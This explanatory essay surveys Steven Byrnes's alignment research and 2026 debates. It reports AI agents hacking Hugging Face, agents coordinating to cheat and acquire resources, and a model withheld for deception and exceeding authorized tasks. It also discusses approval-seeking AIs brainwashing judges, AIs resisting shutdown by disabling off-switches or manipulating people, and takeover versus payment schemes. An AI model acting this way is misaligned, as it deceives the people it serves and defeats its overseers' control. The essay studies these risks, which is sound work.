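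Byrnes thinks an AI that earns reward when its supervisor smiles would more likely come to want the smile than to value kindness, even if it happened to act kindly early on and was rewarded for it. The smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly. This argument is plausible for simple rewards, but it is a prediction about which concept the AI will come to value and doesn't follow from the algorithm alone.

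### What evolution shows

Another objection is that if ruthlessness is so effective, it is unclear why evolution produced people who mostly are not ruthless. One commenter suggested that something like morality must have worked better with limited data and computing power.

Byrnes sees the human brain as a consequentialist learner with an unusual reward function. Evolution found that function by trying out whole learning algorithms, with each trial lasting a lifetime. AI companies don't have enough computing power for such a search. Byrnes cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra which implies that evolution used about a quadrillion times as much computation as training GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. Programmers instead write the reward function themselves, and ordinary training does not improve it.

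Byrnes adds that some human sociopaths are intelligent and competent, so an AI could presumably become very capable without a conscience. He also doubts that groups of kind AIs would outcompete groups of callous ones, since callous AIs could cooperate through contracts or work together as copies of a single AI. Human morality shows that reinforcement learning can produce agents that care about others, but it gives little reason to expect this from a reward function written for another purpose.

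### Where language models get their abilities

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to be evidence against this argument because they are often considerate. Byrnes answers that they get most of their abilities by imitation. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of mostly human text, then outputs its predictions. Brains do not turn predictions directly into actions in this way. Someone watching a skateboarder predicts sights and sounds, not commands to their own muscles, and takes up skateboarding only if they want to. A pretrained LLM copies people without any desire to do so, and most of the people it copies are not ruthless.

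Developers then add reinforcement learning. They may reward answers that human judges prefer, or answers that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. *Foom & Doom 2* compares the stages using invented figures for the chance that an LLM correctly answers a difficult proof question. The chance rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training to 30% at the end. One can measure each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit doubles the chance.

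| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Human feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, published in July 2026, Byrnes gives another invented example in which imitation supplies 322 bits, or 97% of the total, and reinforcement learning supplies 10.

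These counts don't necessarily show what governs an LLM's motives. A chess program that always plays its best move and one that always plays its worst could differ by a single bit. Most of the 156 bits in the table rule out gibberish, which has little to do with motives. One commenter argued that pretraining fills an LLM with facts, such as a particular bakery's best-known pastry, while reinforcement learning may shape its goals and general reasoning, which take far less information to specify.

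The count also changes with the length of the task. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the problem then rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes used these step probabilities to argue that such training can make an LLM succeed without teaching it anything really new. He also notes that a longer answer is less likely to appear by chance before any training, so pretraining would still supply most of the bits.

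He told the commenter that pretraining shapes goals too. An LLM that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat has learned something like a goal and may act on it once it can use tools. But he agreed that nobody can calculate in advance how quickly reinforcement learning wears away the niceness an LLM gets from human text.

In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes traced different kinds of misbehavior to stages of training. He argued that imitation brings in human vices, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried in 2023 to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Rewarding a model for human approval produces flattery, rewarding it for passing automatic checks produces ruthless literalism, and rewarding it for another LLM's approval produces attempts to trick that LLM. He expects more of each kind of misbehavior as developers do more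 of the corresponding training.

### Superintelligence and the evidence of 2026

Byrnes does not think that sticking to LLMs would make superintelligence safe. He sees two possibilities. The first is that LLMs keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human knowledge and somebody will reach superintelligence by another, consequentialist method. The second is that somebody finds a way to take LLMs to superintelligence, which he thinks would require making them thoroughly consequentialist. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases, and *Foom & Doom 1* makes clear that he thinks the first is more likely.

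A commenter proposed a third possibility, that reinforcement learning might turn an LLM into a consequentialist that kept the human-like goals it had learned by imitation. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To build up new sciences there, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas by whether they help achieve goals. Over the centuries, the effects of this selection would outweigh the influence of the original human text. The commenter pointed out that humans have made the same kind of progress without becoming ruthless. Progress in the sealed world may well require consequentialism, but Byrnes's argument does not rule out that human-like concern could survive there.

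LLMs made a lot of progress in mathematics in 2026. In August, Collas (2026) wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that LLMs had begun refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that an LLM had made progress on the distribution of prime numbers but not on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous related conjecture. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis.

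Commenting on earlier results in July, Byrnes said that mathematicians could quickly understand them using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with the 200 years people spent building modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after days of playing itself. On this view, LLMs are extending the human mathematics they learned by imitation and have not built their own body of ideas.

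But human experts had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and it is hard to say how much further an LLM would have to go to count as far beyond its training data. Byrnes admits that he finds it tricky to derive concrete predictions from the limit he believes in. The proofs make the first possibility look less secure than it did in February. They do not test his claim about ruthlessness, since he would expect ruthlessness either way.

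In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Byrnes cites the attack as an example of what automatic checks produce. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that also debated and chose leaders. The cheating fits Byrnes's account of reinforcement learning, but the debates look more like behavior learned from human text.

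Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Byrnes would expect this if more reinforcement learning dilutes good behavior, but the reports do not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause. A more hopeful reading is that the tests worked. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, out by November. A successor that does better on tests could have better motives or be better at hiding bad ones.

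Alignment training, the general name for efforts to give models good motives, has had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test was very different from giving advice. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits. In December, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

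*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey some of what they mean and value to an LLM, which makes alignment tractable, though not solved. Kutasov and colleagues' results support this for present-day models. Byrnes can accept this argument, because an LLM starts with a large stock of human concepts and habits that training can draw out. A brain-like AGI would also learn about human values, but only as facts about the people around it, and he thinks nothing in its training would make it share them.

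Byrnes still thinks the same danger matters most. In *My AGI safety research*, published on December 4, Byrnes (2026) says he is working on the same threat as in 2019, a learning algorithm that is different from LLMs and more powerful, like the one in the human brain. In July he had been confident that future LLMs would not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, and he leaned, less confidently, toward thinking they could not wipe out humanity.

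## Where non-consequentialist motives might come from

Byrnes fears an AI that learns the way the human brain does, but the brain is also his best evidence that such an AI need not be ruthless. He thinks people learn what to want by reinforcement learning, yet most still keep promises they could safely break. He attributes this to part of the human reward function, and has spent years trying to understand how that part works and whether programmers could write something like it.

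In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. That reward is behaviorist, so he expects the robot to want only to look obedient. One can write such a reward as r = R(x), where x is the robot's behavior and its results. The reward Byrnes attributes to people has the form

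r = R(x, m),

where m is what the person is thinking. Two people who tell the same undetected lie have the same x. But if one of them imagines how a friend would feel about it, the thought itself can be unpleasant, and that person learns to dislike lying even though nobody found out.

### How a thought could produce reward

Genes cannot specify what a thought about a friend will look like in a particular brain, because the brain builds its concepts from experience. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains how innate reactions can still apply to thoughts, using the example of spiders. Evolution can equip a brain to react to the sight of a big spider, but not directly to the belief that a spider is behind the sofa. If only the sight produced a bad feeling, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions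 from whatever it is thinking about, and that these predictions can trigger real rewards and punishments. The thought of a hidden spider has enough in common with the sight of one to set off the same reaction.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint of work Byrnes first posted in 2024, applies the idea to people. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking together switch on a signal that another person is present. Learned predictions switch on the same signal when someone thinks about an absent friend.

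This is a hypothesis. The preprint draws on research into visual detectors in the midbrain, learning in the amygdala and the brainstem's control of attention, which supports some of the components but not the whole circuit. Byrnes also thinks the brain classes people as friends or enemies using two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness cells do. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), he says scientists have not yet identified these groups, and guesses they are among hundreds of unstudied ones in the hypothalamus. Finding them in humans would be hard. Brain scanners cannot readily show the hypothalamus because it is so small, according to an interview in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour*.

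One critic of the *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposal argued that it predicts too many fears, since someone who sees a spider in a dark corner should also learn to fear the corner, the person nearby and the fabric they are wearing. Byrnes replied that attention shifts about ten times a second, and that the brainstem forces it onto the spider at the moment of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his general view that AI researchers can learn from how the brain's innate systems steer its learning, but it does not support the specific circuit he proposes.

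### Sympathy and approval

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. But the easiest way to stop feeling bad about someone's suffering is to look away, or to decide that the person is an enemy or hardly a person at all. When sympathy does lead to action, it aims at how people feel and ignores what they want. Byrnes sees its influence in the temptation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and in the history of lobotomy. A superintelligence with no other motive would be pursuing a kinder goal than paperclips, but just as ruthlessly. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most bliss.

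In people, Approval Reward usually prevents this. It is strongest when someone is with a person they like, whom Byrnes calls Zoe, and Zoe is paying attention to them. Seeing Zoe pleased is then rewarding. Imagining what Zoe would think comes to have a similar effect, and over time this becomes pride in being honest, helpful or respectful of other people's wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also explains much of human patience. Someone saving for a car has less to spend now, but also enjoys being the kind of person who saves.

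Approval Reward also changes how an agent regards its own goals. An ordinary reinforcement learner that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it is less likely to find a cure if it stops wanting one. People judge their desires largely by whether those they admire would approve of those desires, so they can welcome a change in their values. An AI with Approval Reward might be easier to correct, but its good motives would also be less protected against change.

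Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak Approval and Sympathy Reward. He expects AIs trained by reinforcement learning to lack both unless programmers add them. Asked whether Approval Reward would make an AGI safe, he said he had "strong concerns" that it wouldn't, but no proof that it couldn't.

### An admired person inside the planner

In March 2026 Byrnes connected this psychology to Paul Christiano's older idea of an AI that does only what its supervisor would approve of. Christiano proposed building such an AI through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Byrnes thinks would not work well. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is Byrnes's attempt to keep the idea without relying on IDA. The post starts from a comparison that the alignment researcher Abram Demski made in 2018.

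Suppose an AI can edit its utility function, which is currently U, and that plan p would lead to outcome o and leave the AI with a new function Uₚ. If the AI ranks plans by Uₚ(o), its best plan is to install a function that gives everything a perfect score. If it ranks them by U(o), that plan scores very low, because it produces nothing the AI currently values.

If a human judge replaces the function, an AI that wants the judge's approval after the plan is finished has a reason to deceive or brainwash the judge. An AI that instead evaluates the plan by what the judge would think of it now will reject brainwashing, because the idea would appall the judge.

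Byrnes thinks human pride works in the second way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning it is disgusted, so Alex feels bad about the idea and usually drops it. He might still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons, since imagined disapproval is only one influence on his decision.

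Building this into an AI raises two problems, and Byrnes offers no solution to either. First, the AI would probably need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than a real supervisor could carry out, so it needs a learned model of the supervisor, and that model may be wrong. Second, even an accurate model could not evaluate a plan that the supervisor would be unable to judge. For example, an AI inventing nanotechnology might consider an experiment that depends on concepts no human has.

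A commenter pressed the first one, arguing that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. The commenter added that people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy seem to want approval from real colleagues, not imaginary ones. Byrnes replied that the post contained no alignment plan. He cares little about what most people do, because if even a few people sometimes act on their self-image when they expect people they love to despise them for it, a brain can work that way and researchers can study how.

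That answers the point about colleagues but not the one about the lack of correction. In July Byrnes described a dilemma that makes this lack hard to fix. If outside feedback keeps updating an AI's sense of good and bad, the AI will eventually reach situations where the feedback rewards the wrong thing. If the updates stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned earlier no longer means what it did. Byrnes leans toward continued learning, mainly because people already live with the risks of it.

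### Whether pride survives power

The dilemma comes from *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), in which Byrnes imagines that a team has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI and asks him for a better reward function. Much of the post is an argument between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides.

The pessimist suspects that human decency depends on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so it would never picture being found out. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. People with unchecked power often behave badly too, which suggests that pride depends on regular contact with others who can object.

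The optimist points out that some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't manipulate. Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes also reconsiders his own honesty. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but annoying people in public hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. He fears failing to be honest and correct more than he fears losing anyone's good opinion.

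Byrnes concludes that non-consequentialist motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. The evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of introspection and the record of a politician who, as the optimist concedes, never had absolute power.

Byrnes describes two ways that a person, Bob, might come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob's friends may admire wine experts, or Bob may love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them. Byrnes distrusts the first way for an AI. Hugh will express approval every time he approves of the AI, including some times when it has not been honest, so the AI is more likely to learn to seem honest than to be honest. Byrnes prefers the second way, which starts with a desire. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly,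 and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes is unsure how this happens even in humans, and admits that as an engineering plan it seems "crazy and convoluted".

### Whether norms would drift

An AI might want as much bliss as possible and also sincerely want to follow society's norms. In May 2026 Byrnes worried that the desire for bliss would eventually prevail. Without breaking any norm, the AI could gradually shift the norms until people accepted a universe of nothing but bliss.

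The optimist replies, as Byrnes had in the exchange over *Deep Deceptiveness*, that the AI would also use its intelligence to serve its wish to follow norms. It would notice that it was changing the culture, and would object. The pessimist answers that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly anyone intending it. The optimist says that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead. The pessimist then complains that the norm-following motive is supposed to be safe because it is not about the future, yet the optimist now relies on it to protect the future. The optimist sees no contradiction, since people care about their whole life story, including how they act now and what they leave behind.

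The optimist also argues that very strong Sympathy Reward produces ruthless pursuit of bliss and very weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, so some strength in between should do good without taking over, but such a strength may not exist. Suppose that helping someone adds 1 unit of happiness and lowers the AI's pride by 0.1, while a takeover adds 1,000 units and lowers its pride by 1. The AI helps only if it gives each unit of happiness a weight above 0.1, but a takeover beats doing nothing at any weight above 0.001. In this example, no weight makes the AI both helpful and safe unless something else limits the appeal of a takeover.

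Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle. He still thinks drift is a real danger in practice, and does not know what the right balance would be.

### An AI that wants to find the truth

Byrnes currently likes the plan of building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AI best. It could read every book and website but not change anything, and it would want to work out how the world could protect itself from an out-of-control superintelligence, then explain the options to people. He hopes it would tell them unwelcome things and keep pressing the point, as he does. The plan is also easy to explain to developers who dismiss the risk of extinction, as he expects most builders of brain-like AGI will.

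Byrnes says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others seem worse. People might not believe the AI if it recommended something drastic. The AI would also have to care about the future enough to work on the right questions, but not so much that it would escape and act on its own conclusions. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some humans seem to have found it.

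He rates this plan above corrigibility in Christiano's broad sense, meaning an AI that wants to help people with whatever they are doing. An AI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. One that prides itself on being helpful, in the usual sense of the word, will let people stay wrong to keep the conversation pleasant. But honesty does not guarantee corrigibility in the narrow sense, because an honest AI could still tell its makers that it will not let them turn it off.

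### What it means for humans to remain in control

An AI can avoid being shut down by disabling its off-switch or by talking people out of wanting to press it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes looks for a principled line between this kind of manipulation and good advice, and does not find one. People do not have fixed goals that an AI could leave alone, since even a true and relevant fact can change what someone wants.

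Byrnes thinks the ordinary distinction rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as if nothing caused it. The better an AI understood people, the more clearly it would see that all their choices have causes, some of which are the AI's own remarks, and the less sense the distinction would make to it.

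The alternatives he considers have their own costs:

- Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. That would discourage it even from discussing the history of philosophy.
- An AI could give people information without caring what they ended up wanting. Byrnes doubts that it could then teach anyone a difficult idea, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.
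- An AI could steer people toward what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but nobody knows what reward function would make a brain-like AGI want that.

Byrnes does not discuss the 2021 proposal in the post, but the difficulty applies directly to it. That proposal relied on the AI learning the concept "the humans will remain in control" without a formula. The AI might gradually persuade people never to use a switch that still works, and Byrnes now doubts that the concept gives a coherent answer to whether they would still be in control. An AI that also wanted paperclips would have every reason to choose the answer that let it make more of them. Byrnes notes that people who are good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An incoherent concept would be a more serious problem than the lack of a formula, because even a perfect copy of the human concept would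 have the same flaw.

Several commenters thought Byrnes had given up too much. One argued that clear cases are enough, and that users could tell an AI that sincerely followed instructions to report anything they might consider manipulative. Another replied that an AI with its own goal could steer the user away from asking. A third argued that any general intelligence must split problems into parts and keep the process working on one part from overwriting the goals of the others, so a natural form of non-manipulation probably exists. Byrnes answered that people keep the larger goal in mind while working on a part of it, and that the corresponding AI design is the familiar one in which the AI keeps its supervisor's wishes in mind. The third commenter admitted that the argument did not establish what the natural form would be.

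### Paying an AI not to rebel

AIs might not need good motives to be safe. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could offer it a modest, reliable payment that it would prefer to a risky attempt at taking over.

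One utility function with this property is u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the amount of money and k sets how cautious the AI is. However much the AI gains, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability p, people pay a promised sum m with probability q, and the AI gets nothing otherwise. It prefers the payment whenever

q(1 − e^(−km)) > p.

If k is 0.01 per dollar, p is 50% and q is 95%, about $75 is enough. But if p is at least as high as q, no sum is enough. Forethought, the group that published the proposal, accepts that the proposal will not restrain AIs that are almost certain to win.

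In the comments on his July post, Byrnes raised a problem that arises even with weaker AIs. A company asks its risk-averse superintelligence how to stop a rival's ruthless AI from destroying everyone. The AI has three options:

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% chance of ruling the universe, 50% chance of getting nothing before the rival destroys it |
| Give pleasing but useless advice | Certain to get $500 before the rival destroys it |
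| Give honest advice | X% chance of $500 and survival, otherwise nothing before the rival destroys it |

Ruling the universe is worth at least as much to the AI as $500 and survival, so the AI won't prefer honest advice to rebellion unless X is above 50. Byrnes thinks X would often be lower, since people may reject a good plan they don't understand. Making the AI care more about the $500 doesn't solve this, because the AI is certain to earn it by giving the useless advice.

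The commenter defending the proposal called this a genuine flaw, but argued that X could exceed 99 if people let the AI carry out its plans without checking them. Byrnes answered that such an AI would already be free, and could take what it wanted without anyone's $500. The commenter replied that an AI of this kind is no more willing to gamble when it is rich. That is true of the utility function above, but it does not help if taking over is no longer a gamble. Byrnes had made a similar point in the post, warning that a ruthless AI afraid of getting caught will wait for a better plan.

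In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the proposal was unsure whether training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were good enough to try. The defender thought success was more likely with less powerful AIs, which could then help align their successors. Byrnes expects that brain-like AGI would leave very little time to get such help, because he thinks the first one able to do anything important will arrive shortly before one able to wipe out humanity.
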